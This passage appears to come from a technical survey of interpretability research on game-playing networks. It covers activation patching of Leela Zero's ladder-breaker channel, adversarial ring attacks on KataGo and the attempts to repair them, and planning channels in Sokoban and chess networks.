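Du found channel 166 by working backwards from the policy head. The head combines the 256 channels into two grids, using one weight per channel for each grid. A final layer computes 362 logits, one for each point and one for passing, from the grids' 722 numbers. For each point's logit, this layer does little more than add up the two numbers at that point, although its more than 260,000 weights would let it use numbers from anywhere on the board.

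One of the two grids is shifted down by a row. On a 3×3 board with scores from 1 to 9, the arrangement would look like this:

```
Aligned grid    Shifted grid
1 2 3           p p p
4 5 6           1 2 3
7 8 9           4 5 6
```

The shift frees the top row for information about passing (p), but leaves the bottom row's scores only in the aligned grid. Channel 166 contributes most to the aligned grid and channel 24 to the shifted one. Drawn on a board, channel 24 looks like channel 166 moved down by one row. McGrath and colleagues were therefore right, for at least one trained network, to caution against assuming that activations line up with the board.

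Passing doesn't belong to any point on the board, so the network has to store the score for a pass somewhere. Du suggests that the edge is convenient because players use it less than the rest of the board. They use the corners even less, though, and it is unclear why the score isn't stored there. One reader of the post proposed giving a network spare space outside the board, which might make its activations easier to interpret.

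The weights also led to a prediction about passing. The aligned grid contributes slightly to the score for passing, mostly through the third row from the bottom. Because this grid resembles the policy, the network should give passing a higher probability when the best moves are on that row, even though passing is no better than before. Du constructed such a position and compared it with three rotated versions. All four are equivalent in Go, and the network's move probabilities were nearly the same, but the probability of passing was two to three times as high in the predicted orientation as in the others.

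This is good evidence that Du read the weights correctly, because there is no other obvious reason for that orientation to stand out. However, the evidence comes from one artificial position, and the practical effect may be tiny, since a tripled pass probability could mean a rise from only 0.01% to 0.03%.

### The forecast as a chequerboard

The value head first combines the 256 channels into a single grid, which Du calls the value board. The next layer computes 256 features from this grid, and the last layer takes their weighted sum to produce the forecast. Six of these features raise the forecast, 49 lower it, and the other 201 have almost no effect because their weights are below 0.0000001 in magnitude.

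The features that raise the forecast draw on the value board in a chequerboard pattern, and those that lower it draw on a similar pattern, shifted by one column:

```
+ - + - +
- + - + -
+ - + - +
```

Large numbers are good for the player to move on plus points and bad on minus points. The value board can't contain negative numbers because it goes through a ReLU, so storing favourable and unfavourable evidence on different points may help. But splitting the board into left and right halves would work equally well, so this doesn't explain the chequerboard.

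Similar chequerboard patterns are a well-known flaw in networks that generate images. Researchers have traced them to convolutions that skip pixels and to some kinds of pooling, neither of which Leela Zero uses. Du had no explanation for the pattern and knew of no earlier example in a network without these features. A chequerboard in a drawing of Leela Zero's activations may be part of the forecast for the whole game and may have nothing to do with the stones on those points.

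### Fifty pairs of boards

Here is part of a Go board with Black to move, first without and then with a ladder breaker. The third diagram shows the second board after ten moves:

```
No breaker       Breaker          After ten moves
. . . . . B .    . . . . . B .    . . . . . B .
. . . . a W B    . . . . a W B    . . . . B W B
. . . . . . B    . . . . . . B    . . . B W W B
. . . . . . .    . . . . . . .    . . B W W B .
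. . . . . . .    . . . . . . .    . . . W B . .
. . . . . . .    . . W . . . .    . . W . . . .
```

Black starts the ladder at a. In the third diagram, White's group has two liberties, one to the left of its newest stone and one below it. If Black fills one, White plays the other, connects to the breaker and escapes. Black's stones are then scattered and weak, so starting the ladder was a mistake.

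Du generated 50 such pairs of boards, with and without a breaker, and recorded the probability that the policy head gave to the move that continues the ladder. The geometric mean of this probability was 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one (mean log probabilities of −0.925 and −3.375). Evidently the network takes account of simple breakers.

The boards cover only a narrow range of cases. Black is always the attacker, and the chase always runs from the upper right to the lower left. The locations of the ladder and the breaker vary, but Du used only two starting lengths because the network judges shorter and longer ladders much less accurately. Du thinks it handles long ones badly because players almost never play ladders out, so the training games contain few examples. No board had an extra white stone away from the ladder's path, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop is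 specific to breakers.

### The patching score

Activation patching tests which activations cause this drop. It takes three steps:

1. Run the network on the board with the breaker and save the activations.
2. Run it on the board without the breaker, but replace some of the activations with the saved ones.
3. Let the network finish its computation and record the probability of the ladder move.

If the probability stays at 39.7%, the replaced activations don't matter for this judgement, but if it falls to 3.4%, they are enough to produce the whole effect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the technique as a variant of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Setting the activations to zero would also disrupt the network, but it might never encounter zeros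 at that point, whereas the saved activations come from a real computation on a nearly identical board.

Du's score for a patch is

(log p_patched − log p_without) / (log p_with − log p_without),

where p_without and p_with are the probabilities of the ladder move on the two original boards. Using the averages, the denominator is −3.375 + 0.925 = −2.45. If a patch reduces the probability to 11.6%, whose logarithm is −2.15, the score is −1.225 / −2.45 = 50%. The main results convert into probabilities as follows:

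| What is patched | Score | Probability of the ladder move |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 39.7% |
| Channel 244, blocks 0–4 | 15.7% | about 27% |
| Channel 118, blocks 0–4 | 79.9% | about 5.6% |
| Everything | 100% | 3.4% |

Using logarithms affects how large a patch's contribution looks. If the effect were measured by the fall in the probability itself, channel 118 would account for 94% of it and channel 244 for 35%. These add up to more than 100%, so neither scale divides the effect into separate shares for each channel.

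A reader of the post also pointed out that other activations could still matter even if a score is 100%. Some could have the opposite effect, and the positive scores would then add up to more than 100%. Du found a few late blocks that counteract the rest by making the network less confident in the ladder move when there is no breaker. These blocks may keep the network from becoming overconfident, but Du leaves this open.

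### One channel in the first five blocks

Du first patched each channel separately. Thirteen of the 256 scored below 0.1%, and another 91 scored between 0.1% and 1%. Du concludes that a major part of the network plays no role in judging ladders. But the other 152 channels had larger effects, so the computation is still spread widely.

A more precise method, path patching, changes the information that travels along one route and leaves the other routes alone. It works best if each block just adds something to its input. In Leela Zero the ReLU at the end of each block gets in the way, so Du redefined the block's contribution as

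g̃(z) = ReLU(z + g(z)) − z,

which makes the block's output exactly z + g̃(z). Information can then either pass through each block or skip it. Three blocks offer eight routes from input to output, and forty offer about a trillion.

The blocks before block 10 have almost no direct effect on the ladder move, but their indirect effect is large because later blocks use what the first five or so compute. Du therefore looked in those early blocks for a feature that might indicate a ladder breaker and found channel 118.

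Patching channel 118 in blocks 0 to 4 replaces 5 × 361 = 1,805 numbers, about one in 2,000 of the network's activations. That was enough for a score of 79.9%, and no other channel scored close to this when Du patched it in the same way. All five blocks need patching because channel 118 may already affect other channels before block 4, and patching block 4 alone would miss their contribution.

This is much stronger evidence than a probe could provide, because changing the channel changes the move. But the experiment tests only one direction. Putting the channel's activations from the board without a breaker into the board with one would show whether the network can still detect the breaker by other means. If the probability then rose from 3.4% to nearly 39.7%, channel 118 would be necessary as well as largely sufficient.

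Channel 118 doesn't detect ladders. When Du moved a black stone to remove the ladder, the network's preferred moves changed completely, but the channel barely changed. It may respond to any enemy stone in a certain diagonal direction, in which case later blocks have to compute whether there is a ladder for that stone to break. Du didn't investigate how the network detects the ladder itself.

A convolutional network needs separate filters for each direction, so channel 118 should work only for ladders that run towards the lower left. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, who contributed to the project, looked at the other three directions. Each appears to have its own breaker channel, which also emerges early and has a large effect, though the post doesn't give scores for these channels.

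### As early as the architecture allows

Each block extends the reach of the convolutions by two points, from three after block 0 to 11 after block 4. In Du's example board, the breaker is so far from the ladder move that information about it takes at least four blocks to reach the move. Channel 118 differs greatly by block 4 depending on whether there is a breaker, so the network evaluates the ladder about as early as it can.

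This may not hold for every breaker. A breaker 14 points away can't affect activations at the ladder until block 6, so patching channel 118 in the first five blocks might be less effective in that case. Du reports only the average over boards with breakers at various distances. Sorting the scores by distance would show whether the signal arrives later when the breaker is farther away.

### How the signal forms

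Du also tried to trace where channel 118 gets its information. An iterative search with path patching found 154 important combinations of block and channel:

| Block | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important channels | 41 | 58 | 37 | 18 |

Some channels appear in more than one block, so the 154 combinations of channel and block include 89 different channels. Patching only the routes through these combinations gives a score of 31.5%, which would bring the probability of the ladder move down to about 18%. Du therefore needed 15% of the 1,024 combinations in the first four blocks to explain roughly 40% of the effect of channel 118.

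The result lists the 89 contributing channels without explaining what each represents or how the filters combine them. The rest of the network is even harder to trace, because a complete account would require selecting from 40 × 256 = 10,240 combinations of block and channel. The largest comparable study at the time, of the language model GPT-2, dealt with 156 components. Du considered such a search impractical and doubted that a huge list of components would be informative.

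### Rule of thumb or calculation?

Du wanted partly to find out whether Leela Zero does something like a search inside the network. A few channels seemed to play out the ladder, with activations that spread along its path, but they had no causal effect on the ladder move. Du concludes that the network judges ladders with simple heuristics rather than search. These channels show why visualizations of activations need testing, since they could easily have been presented as evidence of planning.

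The early appearance of the signal is a weaker argument against calculation. Each player has only one sensible move at every step of a ladder, so playing it out only requires following a diagonal until something gets in the way, without comparing alternatives. The eleven convolutions up to block 4 can follow a diagonal for eleven points. This process would count as a heuristic or a very simple calculation, depending on the definition. Deciding what channel 118 does would require knowing how its signal forms, which remains mostly unexplained.

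### Smaller networks and harder breakers

Ladders are a known weakness of Go programs that learn from self-play. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still gives ELF OpenGo's trouble with them as an example of the flaws in otherwise superhuman programs. Leela Zero's earlier networks had the same problem, as the amateur player xela, in *How LZ reads out ladders*, found by testing seven of them on one working and one broken ladder. The table shows the probability that each network gave to starting the ladder:

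| Network | Blocks | Working ladder | Broken ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% |

Only the 40-block network distinguishes the two positions. The nearest breaking stone is twelve rows from the ladder move, just beyond the 11-point reach of five blocks. The networks with 10, 15 and 20 blocks had more than enough reach but still didn't distinguish the positions, so reach alone is not enough. Because the later networks also had more training, the table doesn't show whether depth or training made the difference.

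Because the judgement is complete by block 4, Du suggests that Leela Zero uses its weights inefficiently and that wider, shallower networks might be better. But a network may need many blocks to use a signal that takes only five blocks to compute, and none of the shallower networks that xela tested judged the broken ladder correctly without search.

Search helped only the smallest networks. With 2,000 simulations, the networks with five and six blocks chose a different move, but those with 10, 15 and 20 blocks each used more than 1,800 simulations on the mistaken ladder move. After White started the ladder, the 10-block network ranked Black's escape third, with a probability of 6%. The search followed the escape for a few steps, reached a position that the network rated 79% in White's favour, and stopped before the chase reached the ladder breaker.

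The 40-block network may have succeeded on this pair without judging the ladder. The two positions differ in the colour of the stones in all three other corners, and a forum member called Uberdude pointed out that the network might just associate a black stone in the far corner with a failed ladder. Uberdude suggested moving the breaker one point at a time until it no longer breaks the ladder and checking whether the network's output changes accordingly. The same series of boards would also be a good test of channel 118, showing exactly which points the channel responds to.

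A later Leela Zero network failed on a less direct kind of ladder breaker. In an example from the same thread, Black places a stone where White's own stones would have to go during the chase, which also breaks the ladder. White should respond to this threat, but the network preferred a move that left the ladder broken. In 1.3 million simulations, the search explored Black's escape only three times. Once another user, ez4u, played the escape on the board, the program needed only about 2,000 simulations to rate White's position as bad. KataGo handled the position in 252 simulations, probably helped by its ladder planes. Du's experiment includes only breakers in the path of the fleeing group, so it can't show whether channel 118 misses the other kind.

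### Later work

Nobody appears to have replicated the ladder experiment, and Du has not published a follow-up. The post did not include code. One reader asked for it, noting that Leela Zero is not easy to load into standard research software. Du had suggested applying the same methods to earlier and smaller Leela Zero networks to find when they learned to judge ladders. The networks in the table would be obvious candidates.

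Researchers have since used similar methods on other games. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) patched activations in a chess transformer and found signs of look-ahead, which Du did not find. The closest match to Du's study is *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which examines a convolutional network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Like Du's study, it identifies single channels with a clear meaning and confirms their effect by intervention. Unlike Du's account of channel 118, it also explains from the filter weights how the signals in these channels form, and it finds the same kinds of filters in four separately trained networks.

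## What failures reveal: miscounted groups in Go

A network can count a group's liberties exactly or use a shortcut that nearly always gives the same answer. Only positions where the shortcut fails can reveal which method the network uses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found a large family of such positions for KataGo, in which a group of stones forms a closed ring.

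### A ring that KataGo misjudges

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The method resembles AlphaZero's, except that the adversary plays against KataGo instead of itself, and its search uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

A first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. After the researchers blocked this trick and trained again, the new adversary learned to capture a ring of KataGo's stones. In a typical game, it places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it. The surrounding stones form a ring, which the adversary encloses from outside and captures. For most of the game KataGo forecasts a win with over 99% confidence, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

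| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used 600 simulations per move throughout. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move is much stronger than the best human players, yet the adversary loses to amateurs. More search helps KataGo. In ten decisive positions that it had misplayed with 1,600 simulations, it found a correct move in eight when given 500,000. But in five positions from games that it lost with a million simulations per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

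Without further training, the same adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These low rates probably understate the weakness, because the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies. Wu, writing as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, reports that both programs had a lot of trouble with ring-shaped groups when he tested them directly.

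People can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 against a KataGo bot on a public server. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 simulations per move. Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo and two more programs in the same way. The failure therefore doesn't depend on a memorised sequence of moves or on one network's weights.

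### Closing the ring with one stone

To find where the error arises, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on pairs of nearly identical boards, one with the ring closed and one with it broken. They changed the colour of one stone or two neighbouring stones, or moved a stone by one point. These changes did not affect the best moves, the liberty counts or whether each group was alive or dead, and they shifted the score by at most one point. Yet on the pairs where the ring was dead, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

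The network has 40 blocks, and the researchers ran it without search. Up to the 24th block, the activations on the two boards are fairly similar. At the 25th, two or three of the 256 channels differ strongly over the whole board. (This is layer 26 in the paper, apparently because the initial convolution is counted as layer 1.) The same channels stand out in a second, hand-built pair. They differ less in a pair where the ring is alive anyway, and not noticeably in a control pair where the ring has a gap on both boards.

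The team also kept the board fixed and compared nine successive versions of KataGo, the last two of which had been trained on ring positions. The activations of these two differ little from those of the other versions in roughly the first ten blocks, but differ clearly from about the 20th block onwards. At the 25th block, this training changes the activations in much the same way as breaking the ring does.

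These channels may track a summary such as who is ahead, rather than the faulty judgement of the ring. Their activations differ at all 361 points, which would be strange for a feature that describes one group, but KataGo's global pooling can spread a summary across the board in a single step. The sign of the activations also depends on whose turn it is, as it would for such a summary. Breaking the ring changes KataGo's forecast, so a channel that tracks the forecast would respond as well. The fainter difference for the living ring fits this reading, since KataGo is winning on both of those boards.

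Wang and colleagues accept that the channels may not be the root cause. A further control would use an ordinary group that is alive on one board and dead on the other. If the same channels responded, they would be tracking whether the group is alive rather than whether it forms a ring. Patching them, as Du did with Leela Zero's ladder channel, would show whether they affect the forecast.

### A count that goes round the ring

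Wu's explanation starts from the fact that a convolution passes information only between neighbouring points, so a natural way to count the liberties of a large group is to pass subtotals from stone to stone. For example, a stone with one liberty of its own that receives a subtotal of three from the east passes four to the west. In a group without loops, every subtotal starts at one end and stops at another, which can't happen in a ring because it has no ends.

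Here the numbers are black stones, and a and b are the only liberties:

```
Closed ring      Broken ring
. W W W .        . W W W .
W 1 2 3 W        W 1 2 3 W
W 8 a 4 W        W W a 4 W
W 7 6 5 b        W 7 6 5 b
. W W W .        . W W W .
```

Black has two liberties on both boards. Credit a to stone 2 and b to stone 5, so that each counts once, and pass the subtotals clockwise. If ℓᵢ is the number of liberties credited to stone i, its subtotal cᵢ starts at ℓᵢ, and each step replaces it with

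cᵢ = ℓᵢ + cᵢ₋₁,

where cᵢ₋₁ is the previous stone's subtotal before the step. On the closed ring, the stone before 1 is 8. On the broken ring, stone 1 has nothing before it. These are the subtotals at stone 7:

| Steps | Broken ring | Closed ring |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2 | 4 |
| 23 | 2 | 6 |

The broken ring's count stops at the correct number, while the closed ring's count grows by two with every lap. If the network passes eyes along, it overcounts them in the same way. The ring has one eye, at a, but a second lap counts it again, and two eyes would make the group permanently safe.

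According to Wu, a real network handles a ring this small correctly because a few convolutions cover the whole shape and such rings form around eyes in every game. Large rings are rare, and Wu estimates that the simple method works on more than 99.9% of positions in natural games. Where it miscounts, the group is often alive anyway, so training provides little pressure to learn a more complicated method.

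If subtotals travel in both directions around a ring, they start to overlap after about half a lap, so the effect of closing the ring should appear in later blocks when the ring is longer. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction. The adversary wins only on boards of at least 12×12, which hints that size matters, but a smaller board also leaves less room to enclose a ring from outside.

Wu also edited positions to break the ring while keeping the enemy stones inside it surrounded, and KataGo no longer misjudged them. The error therefore depends on the ring being closed, not just on a group surrounding enemy stones. This doesn't show that the network counts anything twice. It might instead have learned that groups in a ring are safe, which is usually true in the few training examples. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation.

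### Eyes or liberties?

Wu suspects that miscounting eyes matters more than miscounting liberties. He saw the same misjudgement of eyes when he tried out positions on several networks. He also expects it because two eyes guarantee life, so groups with two eyes survive almost without exception in the training games, and a network that miscounts one eye as two will change its judgement of the group from dead to alive. The effect of liberties depends on the surrounding groups. A group with ten liberties and no eyes is dead if the groups around it can't be captured, so a network that counts twenty liberties won't necessarily judge it safe.

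He also has a practical reason. A researcher looking for an eye count in the activations only has to distinguish none, one and two. Liberties are harder to define, because strong players care less about the literal number than about how many moves the opponent needs to capture the group. For example, a group with two liberties takes three moves to capture if the opponent must first make a protective connection.

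KataGo's input planes give another reason to think the network misjudges the ring's eyes. Some of them mark every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties, and because a program computes them, they are correct for rings too. In some games the ring may already be impossible to save when it gets down to three liberties and the planes first mark it. But in a sample of games against KataGo with 1,600 simulations, its last chance to win came on average 6.4 moves before the capture. If that counts both players' moves, the adversary needed only about three more, so the planes often marked the ring while KataGo could still win. A network that evaluates the ring as having two eyes would leave it undefended however few liberties it had.

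Users of Leela Zero, which has no liberty planes, found that it sometimes made a more basic mistake, failing to detect that a large group was in atari. Wu says that networks of this kind count the liberties of small groups well but have trouble with large, sprawling ones. As far as he could tell, adding liberty counts to the input eliminated these errors. The ring problem persisted even with liberty counts in the input, so miscounting literal liberties is probably not its only cause.

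However, having the exact number in the input doesn't guarantee that the network uses it well. Partway through its training, Wang and colleagues' adversary was beating a version of KataGo that played without search by capturing large groups, most of which weren't rings. KataGo often filled one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups, then lost the whole connected group on the next move.

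Rings with different numbers of eyes and liberties could separate the explanations. These are the predictions for KataGo if the ring is dead:

| Dead ring | Eyes counted twice | Liberties counted twice | Rings assumed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No eyes, many liberties | Judged correctly | Probably judged too safe | Judged too safe |
| One eye, two liberties | Judged too safe | Judged correctly | Judged too safe |

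The eyeless ring must not have even a partial eye, because a partial count could also travel around the ring and add up. The next step would be to find a channel whose activation rises when the ring closes, replace that activation with its value from the broken ring, and check whether the forecast becomes correct.

Double counting may not be the only cause. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu also blames a rule of thumb for recognising false eyes, which the opponent can destroy by capturing some of the stones around them. Roughly, the rule treats an eye as false if the opponent controls at least two of its four diagonal neighbours. But in a ring, the stones around such an eye may be connected the long way round, which makes the eye real. A group called the two-headed dragon lives with two of these eyes. A network that followed the rule would classify this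 living group as dead, the opposite of the mistake that the adversary exploits. Networks may therefore misjudge rings in both directions, for different reasons.

### Stones that shouldn't matter

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for errors in single positions instead of whole games. They took positions from game records and added one or two meaningless stones inside one side's territory. A stone counted as meaningless if it changed the chances of winning no more than a pass would, as judged by a strong program with 800 simulations. An attack on the choice of move succeeded if the tested program played well in the original position and made a clear mistake in the altered one.

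With two added stones, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against networks without search. KataGo with 50 simulations made a losing move in 58% of games from AlphaGo Zero's self-play. In one case it saved four of its own stones instead of capturing a much larger white group. Amateur players who checked the examples agreed that 90% of the moves were obviously inferior.

These errors are hard to trace to a feature. The attack tries many placements and keeps whatever works, so the successful ones may have nothing in common. Wang and colleagues also object that the added stones enter the input as the latest moves. KataGo's history planes then include a pointless move by KataGo itself, which would hardly ever happen in its training games. The network may be reacting to this strange history rather than to the stones. Putting the same stones earlier in the order of moves would separate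 the two effects.

### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions. He included contrasting examples, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of games against KataGo without search and none of 400 with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the repaired network at 4,096 simulations. It still captured rings, but in a sample game the ring was in the middle of one side instead of the corner. Against the old KataGo, the retrained adversary's win rate fell from 97% to 56%, so the attack had become specialised as well.

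Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each. All of the attacks in this table capture rings:

| Defence | KataGo-style program's simulations | Won by the new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
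| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer instead of convolutions | 65,536 | 78% |

In the nine rounds, the researchers alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and the adversary against the latest KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, each defender usually beat the adversaries it had trained against. To people, the new attacks look like minor variations in the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. The defenders seem to have learned particular kinds of ring rather than a correct way to judge groups, which should have handled these variations.

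The repairs still had some effect. Another new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the final defender's computation, won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. Wu also warns against drawing strong conclusions from which variation an adversary finds. Ring fights differ in eye size, the liberties of each group and the presence of kos, and once an adversary has found one combination that works, training does not reward it for finding others.

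One attack that did not involve rings won 91% of games at 512 simulations against KataGo's December 2023 network. It exploited superko, a rule against repeating an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo gives up two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture. The input specifies which version of the rule applies, but Wu found that changing this input did not affect the network's predictions in these positions. Wu guesses that the rule matters so rarely that the network has learned to ignore it in this shape.

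### Do networks with attention share the weakness?

The transformer in the table is the strongest evidence against blaming convolution alone, since attention can combine subtotals without passing them from neighbour to neighbour and the network still failed. Tseng and colleagues trained this 16-layer transformer entirely on its own self-play games, and it reached roughly the level of top human players with 32,768 simulations. At 512 simulations, it still lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. It also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11.

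Double counting is still possible, because a transformer also has to work out which stones are connected and might do so by following the group over several layers. But the result weakens the argument that convolution's short reach causes the failure, and makes the scarcity of large rings in self-play a more likely common cause.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports a better result for a hybrid network. It compares a network of ten residual blocks with one in which three of the ten blocks are transformer blocks, both trained on human games. They were tested in 720 games against Wang and colleagues' adversary, starting from positions that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded against the convolutional network in 70% of the games and against the hybrid in 24%.

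The researchers also had both networks predict who would own the ring's stones at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean squared error fell from 2.58 to 1.07 with the hybrid. Always predicting 0 (undecided) would score 1, so the hybrid's predictions were still poor on average. They may have been right in most games and confidently wrong in the rest, since squared errors of 4 in a quarter of the positions and 0 elsewhere would also average 1. Nobody trained a new adversary against the hybrid, a test the other defences failed.

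There appears to be no published attack on KataGo's own 2026 transformer networks. In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still calls the problem unsolved, because eyes, liberties, kos and neighbouring groups can combine in too many ways for added examples to cover.

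## Evidence of planned moves in recurrent and attention-based networks

Leela Zero seems to evaluate ladders, which are long lines of forced moves, without simulating the moves inside its network. Other game networks do represent moves several plies ahead, at least in some positions. The most detailed evidence comes from recurrent convolutional networks that play the puzzle Sokoban and from the transformer of Leela Chess Zero, both of which are related to AlphaZero's network.

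### Future pushes in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that plays Sokoban well. The version that later researchers analyzed has three convolutional layers of 32 channels each and runs through all three layers three times before each move. The network is recurrent, so its channels keep their contents from one move to the next, whereas AlphaZero's network processes each position from scratch. The DRC uses no tree search and learns only from rewards.

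In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a DRC whose input is a stack of seven 8×8 planes. They defined two concepts for every square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The value of each concept is one of the four directions or "never". These concepts depend on what the network will do, unlike Stockfish's terms in the chess experiments.

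The linear probe for a square read only the 32 activations at that square. With 160 weights, it could hardly compute a route by itself, but it did far better than probes on the input planes. Giving the probe the eight neighbouring squares as well helped very little, so the network stores this information on the squares it concerns. The researchers made the network stand still for five steps at the start of a level. During the wait, the probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate, which suggests that it was still improving its plan.

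To test whether the network uses this information, Bush and colleagues built 400 levels with a short route and a long one, 200 in which the choice concerns the player's own route and 200 in which it concerns a box's. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, compared with adding random directions of similar size:

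| Layer | Player's route | Random | Box's route | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

For the player's route, success varied between random directions with a standard deviation of more than 30 points, so disturbing the activations on the short route is sometimes enough to change the player's moves. The probes' directions worked much more reliably, and in the example levels the whole decoded plan changed along with the moves.

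### Channels that hold the path

Taufeeque and colleagues found that single channels of a DRC hold the plan, so that no probe is necessary. Their network receives the board as an image in three colour planes. They inspected all 96 of its channels:

| Channels | What they mark |
|---|---|
| 20 | Squares where a box will move in a given direction |
| 10 | Squares where the player will move in a given direction |
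| 29 | Several directions combined |
| 8 | The player's next move |
| 8 | Targets, boxes or the player |
| 21 | No clear pattern |

The first three rows make up 59 "path channels". Short-term channels hold the moves of roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels hold later ones. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second crossing and passes it to a short-term channel when the first is over.

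The researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, but let them recompute their values from the current board. The network's solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to a random 37 of the path channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to force a different next move by changing activations. For box movements, this worked 86.3% of the time using the box channels and 82.5% using a probe. For the player's own movements, it worked 53.2% of the time using the channels and only 20.7% using the probe. The player's channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, which lowers both of the latter figures. They explain that the probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore detect real information and still be wrong about which activations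 to change.

Because the path channels line up with the board, the filters between them show how a plan grows. Here is a simplified version for one row, with a box (B), a target (T) and the channel for pushes to the right:

```
Square             1 2 3 4 5 6
Contents           B . . . . T
Start              1 0 0 0 1 0
One step later     1 1 0 1 1 0
Two steps later    1 1 1 1 1 0
```

Some filters detect the box and mark square 1. Others detect the target and mark square 5, from which a push to the right moves the box onto the target. One filter then repeatedly copies each mark one square to the right, and another copies each mark one square to the left, until the two lines of marks meet. Other filters output negative numbers that stop the marks from running past the ends.

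Routes with corners need another kind of filter, which copies marks from one direction's channel into another's. Its weights are smaller, so a route runs straight unless something is in the way. Walls produce negative numbers, and the copying filters carry these back along a blocked route and erase it, so another route can develop. When there are two candidate routes for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until one route remains. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

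This process favours short routes without measuring their length, because a short route connects sooner and then suppresses the other routes. It differs greatly from AlphaZero's tree search, which evaluates the position at the end of each line. Bush and colleagues still count it as planning, which they define as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences and acting on them. Their evidence for evaluation was examples in which the decoded plan changed after meeting an obstacle, and the negative numbers provide a mechanism for such changes.

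Another test supports this account of the filters. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level after the researchers multiplied the copying filters' weights by 1.4, a change that keeps long routes from fading.

### A Sokoban network without recurrence

The DRC can continue planning while it moves, but AlphaZero's network has only a single pass. The most relevant Sokoban result therefore comes from a network that Bush and colleagues trained without recurrence or pooling, with 24 residual blocks of 32 channels each. They report this preliminary result in an appendix.

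The probes for single squares again found future moves. Their accuracy peaked at about block 10 for box pushes and about block 16 for the player's steps. The researchers suggest that the network first works out where the boxes should go and then how the player has to walk. Four blocks are enough to carry information across an 8×8 board, so the limited reach of each block doesn't by itself explain the slow rise in accuracy. A plan that grows square by square would need the extra blocks, because a route around walls can be much longer than the board is wide.

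The interventions are harder to interpret because they worked very well after the first block, where the probes are less accurate than in later blocks. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network drafts its plan there and refines it afterwards. But an activation that has passed through one block depends only on nearby squares, so it can't contain a route across the board. Adding the "never" direction to a square might instead affect later blocks as a wall would, changing the route without editing any existing plan. The study draws the network's plans for four levels, and in two of them the network had a complete solution by block 10.

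### The third move in Leela Chess Zero

Chess adds an opponent and pieces that can cross the board in one move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues studied a 15-layer transformer from Leela Chess Zero without its tree search. The network represents each square with 768 numbers, so researchers can patch the activations for one square at a time. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned the network to work without past positions so that they would not have to invent a matching history for every altered board.

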